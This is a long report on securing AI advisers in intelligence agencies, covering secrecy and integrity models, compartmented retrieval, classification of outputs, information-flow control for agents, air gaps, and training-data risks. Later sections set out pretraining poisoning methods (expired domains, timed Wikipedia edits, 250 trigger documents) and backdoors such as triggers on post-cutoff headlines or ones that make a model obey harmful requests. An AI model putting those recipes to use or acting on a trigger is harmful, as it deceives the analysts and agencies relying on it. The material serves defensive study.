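On its own, the rule would let a program read a Secret cable and copy it into an unclassified file. Bell and LaPadula later added a second rule, "no writing down", to prevent this. An agency may trust a cleared analyst not to paste a cable into a public web page, but a program can do so because of a bug or a hidden instruction.

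Kenneth Biba's report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) reverses these rules to protect trust instead of secrecy. In the strict version, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. Biba also proposed a milder "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its trust level falls to match any less trusted item it reads. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the civilian example of telephone companies, which want their billing system to see what the switching system is doing but not to affect it.

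Suppose an adviser runs at the Secret level and officials treat its output as trusted. The two sets of rules give these results:

| What the adviser does | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a checked Secret cable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads a web page about shipping | Allowed, because the page is less secret | Forbidden, because the page is less trusted |
| Reads an agent's unchecked Secret rumour | Allowed | Forbidden |
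| Puts a detail from the cable into a web search | Forbidden, because the search company isn't cleared | Allowed, because trusted data may flow to less trusted places |

The table includes the rumour because people easily confuse secrecy with reliability. A fabricator's report can be Top Secret, so every document needs a separate reliability label.

An adviser that strictly obeyed both sets of rules could never read the open web and would miss most early warnings. In practice, agencies let an adviser read untrusted material, then restrict what it can do.

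### Separate networks and the links between them

The oldest way to keep levels apart is to give each its own network of computers. Commercial models now run on such networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced in July that they would run CoreWeave's AI platform inside sealed government facilities for classified work. Each network needs its own copy of the model and the index. The model copies can have identical weights, but they shouldn't share logs or saved conversations.

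Networks that hold secret material still need news stories and satellite images. These can be sent through a one-way transfer device, or data diode, which typically has a light transmitter on the less secret network and only a receiver on the more secret one. Nothing can return, not even confirmation that a file arrived. Because the hardware enforces this, a model on the more secret network couldn't send a diplomatic cable back through the device even if it followed a prompt injection.

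However, a data diode does not check whether documents can be trusted. It lets through a page containing a prompt injection as easily as a genuine one, so the agency still has to screen documents before they enter the index.

Agencies transfer files to less secret networks through cross-domain solutions, which are systems that inspect what passes between networks. Such a system might check a file's classification, reject unfamiliar formats, rebuild the file without hidden data, search it for forbidden words, and send the result to a human reviewer. Inspection works best on rigid formats, such as a message with separate fields for a ship's name, position and time. An AI adviser's prose is much harder to inspect, because a word filter could block a harbour clerk's name but pass a description that could identify the clerk, such as "someone who sees the berthing lists".

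A second model can check an output's meaning instead of its wording. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check in which a separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if its meaning is unrelated to every record. Since the checking model doesn't see the conversation, a user can't prompt it directly. But an intelligence summary is nearly always related to the records it draws on, so this check would block most useful releases.

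A language model may also make mistakes. Bell and LaPadula wanted designers to "insist on absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy", and a language model can't meet that standard. An agency can use one to flag problems for the human reviewer, but shouldn't let it approve releases alone.

### One question across two compartments

Suppose the agency keeps reports from agents in X's harbours in a compartment called Ports, and intercepted naval messages in another called Signals. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance has access to Ports but not Signals, and asks whether the minelayers at pier 4 will sail this week.

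| Document | Label | Can the analyst's search return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's report that crews loaded mines | Secret, Ports | Yes |
| Intercepted order to sail on Friday | Secret, Signals | No |
| Assessment that combines the two | Secret, Ports and Signals | No |
| Satellite image of both ships | Unclassified | Yes |

A well-designed system would handle the question as follows:

1. The software identifies the analyst from the login and looks up the analyst's clearances in the agency's security database. It never takes them from the prompt, because anyone can type "I am cleared for Signals".
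2. It excludes every passage whose label the analyst doesn't satisfy.
3. It ranks the remaining passages by similarity to the question and gives the closest to the model.
4. The model reports that crews loaded mines and that the ships were at pier 4, but gives no sailing date.
5. The software labels the answer "Secret, Ports" and stores the conversation under that label.

The analyst can't extract the sailing order with a clever prompt, because the model has no access to it. German illustrates the same principle with an Iraq analyst whose library contains no classified reports on China, so the adviser can't answer a question about agents there. Most of the people who explain these designs in German's article sell them, but the basic logic is sound. The protection depends, though, on accurate labels and on the model not having learned the secret in training.

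The software has to filter passages by clearance before ranking them. If it ranked everything first, passages from the Signals compartment might fill three of the top five places. Removing them would leave the model with only two passages, even if the analyst was cleared for other useful ones. A notice that three results were withheld would also reveal to the analyst that another compartment holds something about these ships.

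Secrets can also get around the filter. Many systems save answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question, and a saved answer written for a colleague in Signals would give this analyst the date. The software should therefore check clearances before reusing an answer. Embeddings need the same labels as the passages they represent, because they can reveal some of what the text says.

Source grades can also reveal classified information. Suppose an officer with access to both compartments raises the clerk's report from 2 to 1 because an intercept confirms it. Anyone in Ports who sees the new grade can infer that independent confirmation exists. The database should keep a separate grade for each combination of compartments that readers can access, based only on evidence those readers can see. The same report may then be graded 2 for one analyst and 1 for another.

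Compartments also make advice worse. An answer that the AI adviser found no sailing date may reassure a minister even though the agency has the sailing order in another compartment. Every answer should carry the same note, saying that it covers only the material the user's account can search. If the software adds the note for every user, it doesn't reveal whether other material exists.

Some officers need access to both compartments to compare the answers before a major decision. If the intercepts show that X's security service controls the clerk, these officers should be able to lower his grade in Ports without giving the reason.

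### Why training on secrets is different

If the analyst leaves the Ports compartment, an administrator changes one entry in the security database, and the search stops returning the clerk's reports to that analyst. The administrator can't withdraw one person's access to reports that a model has trained on, because the model answers everyone from the same weights, and no identifiable part of those weights holds only Ports material. An engineer can instruct the model not to discuss agents, but a user may find a way around the instruction.

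Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. German writes that the right prompts could reveal the contents of any file used in training. That is probably too strong, because models memorise some passages but retain little of many others. But an agency can't be sure in advance which passages the model will be able to repeat.

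In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the report, which cites a US defense official. The companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the department planned to test the models on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

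The main expected benefit of training a model on secret records is better answers. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, such a model could respond in more detail to situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about. For example, it might learn from 20 years of reporting that a country's navy cancels shore leave before each exercise. A search for "minelayers" might never retrieve those reports.

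Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, raised the main objection, which was that staff could learn things they weren't cleared to know if the whole department shared one model. Mehta was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because only the military would use these models. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but a model that gets too little can't do its job.

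Training a separate model for each set of clearances would solve the problem in principle. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of access. Most would have no users, but engineers would have to train, test and update a model for each of the rest. They could instead leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for each compartment, which the software would load only for users with access. This takes less work, but an administrator still couldn't remove an individual document from a compartment's weights.

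Training also discards the source grades, so a model trained on both the clerk's report and the ministry's denial may repeat either one without its grade of B2 or D5. If the clerk turned out to be a double agent, staff could be confident they had removed his influence only if they went back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on his reports.

An agency could get some of the benefit at much less risk by training on material that every user may read, such as glossaries, report formats and doctrine, and leaving the rest in the index. The model would learn the agency's vocabulary without learning restricted facts, such as a navy's habits.

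It is unclear how far the Pentagon has taken its plan, and there appears to be no public report that training on classified data has begun. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June, allows agencies to use customised models and calls for high-security computing facilities. Its public text doesn't mention training on classified data, but it orders a classified annex within 90 days, which could cover it. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the Pentagon has dropped the idea.

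The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to start joint exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several enclaves (separately secured computing environments). An agency that used such an exchange to share a model trained on secrets in one enclave would also share whatever the model had learned. An exchange therefore needs to record the classification and compartments of each model's training data.

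### Which classification an answer should get

In their guidance on AI data, NSA and its partners say that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data, instead of a separate set of guardrails. They don't explain how to combine inputs with different labels. Military labels already provide a method, because they form what mathematicians call a lattice, as Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains. In a lattice, any two labels have a lowest label that covers both:

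label of the answer = (highest level among the inputs, all of their compartments together)

An answer based on the clerk's report and the intercept would be classified "Secret, Ports and Signals". The question is also an input, so if an analyst types a detail from a Top Secret briefing into the prompt, the answer becomes Top Secret even if every retrieved document is public.

This rule is simple and hard to cheat, but it pushes classifications upwards. Suppose 10% of the passages in an index are Top Secret and the software gives the model five passages per question. If each passage has the same independent chance of being Top Secret, the share of answers that become Top Secret is:

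1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

When answers draw on 20 passages each, 88% become Top Secret. The problem grows if staff file the answers back into the index. Once such answers make up half the index, and 41% of them are Top Secret, about 26% of all passages are Top Secret. The share of new five-passage answers that become Top Secret then rises to about 77%. Real documents cluster by subject, so some desks would have far fewer Top Secret answers and others would have more.

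As a result, fewer people can read each answer, although many answers contain nothing that needs the higher label. The Pentagon already considers over-classification a serious problem in documents that people write. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) quotes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed incorrect classifications for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that over-classified information may not reach allies who need it.

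Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. It could correct labels that are too high, but labels that are too low would undermine clearance-filtered search. The department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. If software labelled all of it and classified 0.1% of it too low, it would expose about 140,000 pages to people who shouldn't see them.

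Agencies can reduce the upward drift by running a question twice. The model first answers from everything the analyst may see. In a fresh session, it then answers a version of the question that is safe to share, using only documents the agency may share with a particular ally. The model in that session hasn't read the more secret material, so the second answer can safely take a lower label. This is more reliable than asking a model to delete the secrets from its first answer, because a conclusion can depend on a secret without mentioning it.

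### Summaries that reveal more than their parts

A summary sometimes needs a higher classification than any of its inputs. Suppose the descriptors on three of the clerk's reports, all Secret, mention different facts about him. Of the harbour's 600 employees, 40 have access to berthing schedules. Nine of those worked on the Tuesday night when crews loaded the mines, and only one of the nine also worked on the dates of the two earlier reports. No single report identifies the clerk, but a summary of all three could allow X's security service to identify him.

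Separate pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, which people who protect secrets call the aggregation problem. Wallin warned that faster declassification could make it worse, because an opponent can combine items that were released separately. An AI adviser also makes it worse because it is good at gathering scattered details. An analyst using one can unintentionally connect three reports that would once have taken a week to connect.

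An answer should therefore carry at least the combined label of its inputs, and a person should be able to raise that label. The agency can require a review when an answer draws on several reports from one source, or when it combines dates, places and access. The software can also log how many reports about each source a user has retrieved, because a user can work out the source's identity from ten narrow questions without asking for a summary.

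### Tracking labels through an AI agent

Labels are harder to manage when the adviser is an agent, a system in which a model chooses a series of steps and uses tools such as search or email. Researchers have adapted an older technique, information-flow control, for agents. The software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as the agent works, and checks them before every tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that tracks both secrecy, as Bell and LaPadula's model does, and integrity, as Biba's does. In its simplest form, FIDES labels data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted. According to *SPA* (2026), the planner, the model that decides what to do next, gets the combined label of everything it has read. As under Biba's low-water mark rule, one untrusted item in the prompt makes the planner's label untrusted, and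 in the same way one secret item makes it secret.

Suppose an agent reads the clerk's report, which is secret and trusted, and then a web page about shipping, which is public and untrusted. Its working material is now secret and untrusted, the most restricted of the four combinations. If it then tries to email a summary to a colleague, the software checks whether the colleague may read the clerk's report and whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send the email. The web page could have influenced it, so a strict policy blocks the email, even if the page was harmless and the analyst had asked for the summary.

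A label can also list the people who may read an item. *Flowsh* (2026) reviews a policy under which data may leave only if every recipient is on the list. If 12 people may read the clerk's report, nine may read the intercept and three are on both lists, a summary of the two can go only to those three. A looser policy allows a release that passes either this confidentiality check or an integrity check, so data can go to an unauthorised reader if no opponent could have influenced the decision to send it. This may suit a company whose staff sometimes need to send documents to outsiders. For compartmented intelligence, an agency should require both checks, because an agent can also send a secret to the wrong person by mistake, without an opponent's influence.

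The main technical obstacle is that nobody can reliably tell which inputs affected which words of a model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, designers have to assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests estimating how much information each output carries about each input. This could help a reviewer decide what to check first, but it seems a poor basis for releasing secrets, because the word "Friday" might be a tiny part of a summary and still reveal the intercepted order.

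These restrictions can stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive, and describes a partial remedy that uses two models. An isolated model reads the untrusted page, and the planner never sees the page's text. In some versions, the planner can receive only a restricted reply, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the question "Does this page report minelayers leaving port?" A prompt injection on the page could then cause a wrong reply but couldn't give the planner a new instruction.

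In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL, one of the systems that use this design, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set of everyday jobs such as handling email and booking travel, while an agent without the protection completed 84%. The gap could be wider for an intelligence desk, where many tasks involve combining documents with different labels.

CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems also assume that the user is trustworthy, because their designers were mainly worried about text planted by outsiders. In an intelligence agency, the software may have to keep a secret from the user, so it must filter material by clearance as well as track labels. Agents that keep notes from one question to the next need particular care, because an unlabelled note could carry the sailing order from a colleague's session into that of an analyst who isn't cleared for Signals.

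An agency can measure how much the checks would disrupt its work before it commits to a policy. Engineers can replay 100 completed tasks on a test network with the checks switched on, and security officers can then decide which blocks were necessary. If most of the unnecessary blocks come from one step, such as reading a web page that triggers restrictions on everything the agent does afterwards, engineers can move that step to an isolated model without loosening the rules for the rest.

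## What a model cut off from the internet still carries from its training data

Labels and filters control what a model reads after an agency installs it. By then the supplier has finished training it, mostly on text from the web. Agencies often run the model behind an air gap, which keeps out much new material but doesn't change what the model has already learned.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap is most useful against leaks. A company that runs a model in its own cloud can see its customers' questions, and an intelligence agency's questions reveal what it is worried about. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), argues for isolated networks in national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It cites Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT, as a warning.

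Isolation also keeps out web pages that an opponent publishes after the agency installs the model, unless somebody copies them onto the isolated network. It also makes trial and error much harder for the opponent. With a public chatbot, an opponent can plant a page, ask the question, see whether the answer changed, and rewrite the page. On an isolated network, the opponent never sees an answer. This protection is weaker if the supplier sells the same model to the public, because the opponent can test pages on that version.

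Viggh and Tsagaratos also count prompt injection and hidden biases among the dangers of cloud models. An air gap protects less against these, because a prompt injection can arrive in a file that staff copy onto the isolated network, and any bias in the model's weights moves there with the model.

A secure data center would preserve any fault planted in a model before the model arrived. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities that would protect models from hostile states, using strict partitions, one-way data links and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. The design is meant to protect integrity as well as secrecy, but it can only stop people from tampering with a model once it is inside.

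### Triggers planted before training

One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

To plant a backdoor in pretraining, an opponent has to get text into the training data. NSA and its partners describe two cheap ways to do this, both from research done in 2023:

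- **Expired domains.** An opponent can buy lapsed web addresses that a dataset links to. The agencies say that control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M. Curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed.
- **Wikipedia snapshots.** Wikipedia publishes a copy of its contents twice a month, at predictable times. An opponent who edits a page just before the copy can get false text into it, even if a volunteer corrects the page an hour later. The 2023 research estimated that opponents could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Copying the pages in random order would make the attack harder, as would holding back edits until someone has reviewed them.

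The dollar figures are old and come from lists of captioned images, so they matter mainly for models that read pictures. Large text collections usually store a copy of each page, and someone who later buys the page's web address can't alter that copy.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can poison a model with far fewer planted documents than researchers used to assume. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The earlier assumption was that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), that would mean about 155,000 planted documents of typical length.

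The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise, so they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If success had depended on that share, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

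Gibberish would do an agency little harm, since the analyst would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A trigger that made the model play down reports of minelaying would be much more dangerous, but the study did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. The largest model they tested is also small by current standards, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold for the models agencies buy today.

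It is also unclear whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into a safe assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test this and describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one study, gibberish triggers survived such training in models of up to 7 billion weights. In another, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers had not inserted them during pretraining.

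An invented trigger phrase may also be unusually easy to teach a model, because no genuine text uses it. Similarly, there might be no genuine articles to counter a planted claim about pier 4 in one of X's harbours, whereas there would be thousands for a famous event. The obscure subjects on which intelligence analysts most need help are therefore probably the easiest to poison.

An air gap gives some protection against a trigger, because an outsider can't type it into the prompt. But the outsider could put the trigger in a press release that the agency is sure to collect. The trigger could also be an ordinary word that analysts type themselves, such as the name of a ship.

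### Slant that nobody had to plant

Governments were publishing their own version of events online long before anyone trained a language model on the web. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open collection of training text, for pages from state media. They distinguished government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl (an automated sweep that copies pages from across the web), but a far larger share in some smaller languages.

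| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The share was 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because those languages have so much other text online. The Chinese figure is probably misleading, though, since Li and colleagues searched by web address. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for the text itself, comparing 189 million Chinese documents from another open collection, CulturaX, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%. Among documents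 that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Since 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the two results agree closely, although the collections differ and the match may be partly luck. Most of the state's wording seems to have reached the training data through other websites that copied it.

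Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They further trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-weight model with little Chinese in its original training data, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese, the original model called China "an autocratic country", while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that it was one.

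This shows that state text can cause a slant, but not how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from it. A model trained on little Chinese text may be easier to slant than one trained on a great deal. For commercial models, the evidence comes from asking the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 75.3% of the time they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China's government. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time.

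Across 37 countries with a language of their own, the models also tended to describe a government more favorably in its own language if the country had less press freedom. Messing (2026), one of the co-authors, repeated the tests on current models. In 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The pattern has lasted, but a correlation can't rule out other causes, such as people in these countries perhaps writing more warmly about their governments without any official script.

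Comparing several suppliers' models may not reveal this kind of slant. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested, including American ones, were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English. Asking each model in both languages would be a better check, though a difference between the answers doesn't show which one is right.

### Poisoning, inherited bias and government control

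Waight and colleagues think the Chinese government's influence on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional, because officials wrote the articles for human readers. They warn that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose, as the operators of the Pravda network may already be doing.

A government can also control a model directly by regulating the company that makes it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these mandated restrictions from biases a model inherits from society through its training data. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Chinese laboratories must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes leaders' names and events such as Tiananmen. Companies must also register AI services with China's internet regulator before launching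 them publicly, and they had registered 611 by November 2025.

The main official tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as US models. It later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that tested this model only in English would have missed most of that agreement.

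CAISI's results need careful interpretation, because its job includes assessing the AI systems of US adversaries and the Commerce Secretary used its DeepSeek report to argue that "American AI dominates". The report measured agreement with only one government's narratives, so a low score doesn't show whether a model favours Washington's. CAISI (2026), the May evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers ability and cost but not narratives. Messing's comparison partly fills that gap, ranking V4 Pro as the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English.

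Other tests suggest that Chinese models differ considerably. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan's National Security Bureau found a pro-China stance and disinformation in answers from five Chinese models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI and found more mixed results. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and called the evidence extensive.

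A slant can spread beyond domestic politics. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". An analyst asking about X's navy might not expect the answer to include China's official position, and might not recognise it.

It is often impossible to tell from a model's answers alone where a slant came from. If models from many countries show the same slant when they answer in a particular language, it probably comes from the training text. The company is more likely to be responsible for a slant that appears only in its own models, whatever the language. But *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once.

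It can be just as hard to tell a backdoor from a bias. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from China's Alibaba, wrote more secure code when the prompt named some clients than when it named others. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that nobody outside Hirundo appeared to have replicated this by 1 November, and that Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model. Even if the finding holds up, the cause could be a planted trigger or an accidental association in the training data.

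As with false documents, the remedy depends on the cause. If the slant comes from ordinary text, there may be no culprit, and the agency should check answers in that language against other evidence. If the supplier is following a government's orders, switching suppliers may be the only good remedy.

### Knowledge that stops at a cutoff date

A model can also be wrong because the world has changed since the supplier stopped collecting text. This affects an agency behind an air gap more than most users, because its model can't search the web and each replacement needs approval. Manson reported that Microsoft's isolated service still needed testing and accreditation by US intelligence agencies when it went live in May 2024.

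If a supplier stops collecting text in January and releases the model in August, and the agency takes five months to approve it, the model's knowledge is a year old when the agency starts using it and two years old after a year of use. The training data is also likely to have less coverage of the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards.

In the strait case, the model might name an admiral whom X has since dismissed, or list four minelayers when X now has six. Both statements were once true, so a test for false narratives wouldn't catch them. The model may write them in the present tense, without a date. Engineers can put the current date and the model's cutoff date in the standing instructions, and require a dated document for any statement about who holds a post, where a ship is or how many weapons a country has.

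NSA and its partners recommend updating models regularly with current data. Each update brings new weights, so the agency has to repeat its tests for slant and triggers. Newer training text isn't necessarily cleaner. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise after mid-2024 came mainly from independent publishers blocking the software that collects web pages. Relabelling doesn't explain the overall increase, because Li and colleagues applied the same 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

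An agency could keep an old model for comparison, provided that analysts don't rely on it for current facts. If the model's supplier stopped collecting text before a propaganda campaign began, its weights can't contain that campaign's claims.

### Filtering the training data

Suppliers can try to remove bad text before training, but NSA and its partners call this a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods. State media text is hard to remove, partly because blocking every known government and news site would have removed only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found. Blocking state media would also remove more than a sixth of the small supply of text in Uyghur.

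The agencies suggest trusting an item crawled from the web only if it appears on many different websites. This works against an opponent who owns one site, but it works badly against a government when hundreds of sites copy its articles.

Filters can still make planted triggers more expensive. If a filter removes a share *f* of the planted documents, and 250 must get through, the opponent has to plant:

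250 / (1 − *f*)

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Random gibberish is fairly easy to catch, but fluent false text is not. Souly and colleagues also describe a 2025 attack that taught a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for the harmful text would have found nothing.

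### Models with open training data

Most suppliers don't publish their training data, but a few do. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, also documents its training data openly, and others can reproduce it. With such a model, an agency can search the training data for X's ministry, count the documents about X's navy, and see which sites they came from. With a closed model, the agency depends on what the supplier discloses.

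Public training data can still contain poisoned text. Both models were trained largely on web data, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that last-minute edits to Wikipedia could have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, a training set built for OLMo. Publishing the data also shows opponents which websites the developers are likely to use again. These models are generally less capable than the leading commercial ones, so an agency might use one to check particular answers rather than as its main adviser.

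The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo answer and the model's training data. If the adviser wrote that both minelayers "have been in dry dock for a month", an analyst could check whether that phrase appears in a ministry press release in the training data. A match wouldn't show that the press release caused the answer, since the phrase may be common. The tool would also miss claims the model had paraphrased. If a commercial newspaper had reprinted an official script, the analyst would see the newspaper's name and might not learn who wrote the script.

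Outsiders can learn a little about what a closed model was trained on. Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data. But a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so a failure to complete a phrase doesn't show that the text was absent.

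### Further training and scans for triggers

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents affected larger models as much as smaller ones, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. This counts against the advice NSA and its partners published in May 2025, which was to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them.

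Further training on clean text seems to help more. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they kept training it on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate varied with how they had inserted the backdoor, in ways they couldn't explain. An agency that has the weights could try this, but it wouldn't know when to stop, because it can't measure a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

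Further training can also add a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training that contained planted examples, the model complied with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. An agency that trains a model on its own files should therefore screen those files at least as carefully as its search index.

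It is hard to verify that further training has removed a model's political slant. Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored answers to political questions in Chinese, then released a version on 31 October 2026 that it said was free of the censorship. The anoni.net article on the Qwen measurements reported finding no independent replication of that work. A model that no longer refuses to discuss a subject may still give the official version of it. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model.

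Researchers scan for a hidden trigger by looking for traces that a backdoor may leave in the model's weights or internal calculations. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, because three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 can form 8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 250 years to test at a million per second. An agency can run such a scan only if it has the weights or the supplier's help.

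Researchers have mostly tried such methods on models that they or their colleagues had poisoned. In a 2024 competition that Souly and colleagues cite, contestants searched for backdoors they knew were there. An agency doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, or whether the trigger would be a strange phrase, a style of writing, an ordinary name or even a recent event. In 2024, Price and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour when they read headlines from after their training cutoff. Tests that use only old documents would never set off such a backdoor, so an agency should include invented future news in its tests. A scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of trigger it can detect.

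### Relying on retrieved documents instead

An agency can leave the weights alone and instruct the model to prefer the documents it retrieves. Retrieved documents do change a model's answers. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Giving a model articles from a country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language.

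The weakness of this remedy, as the same result shows, is that the answer becomes only as good as the index. Retrieving from Wikipedia unsurprisingly improved the models' agreement with Wikipedia's account of who controls a territory, in seven of eight tests. Retrieving from state media reduced that agreement in eight of 16 tests and improved it in two. Retrieving from all the claimants' state media together made answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, so an agency should repeat the test on its own models.

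The instruction also has no effect when the index contains nothing relevant. The model will then tend to answer from its weights, unless the engineers have set it to report that it found no document. The Icelandic study found that such a rule leaves many questions unanswered, but for a question about mines, no answer is usually better than one based on web text of unknown date.

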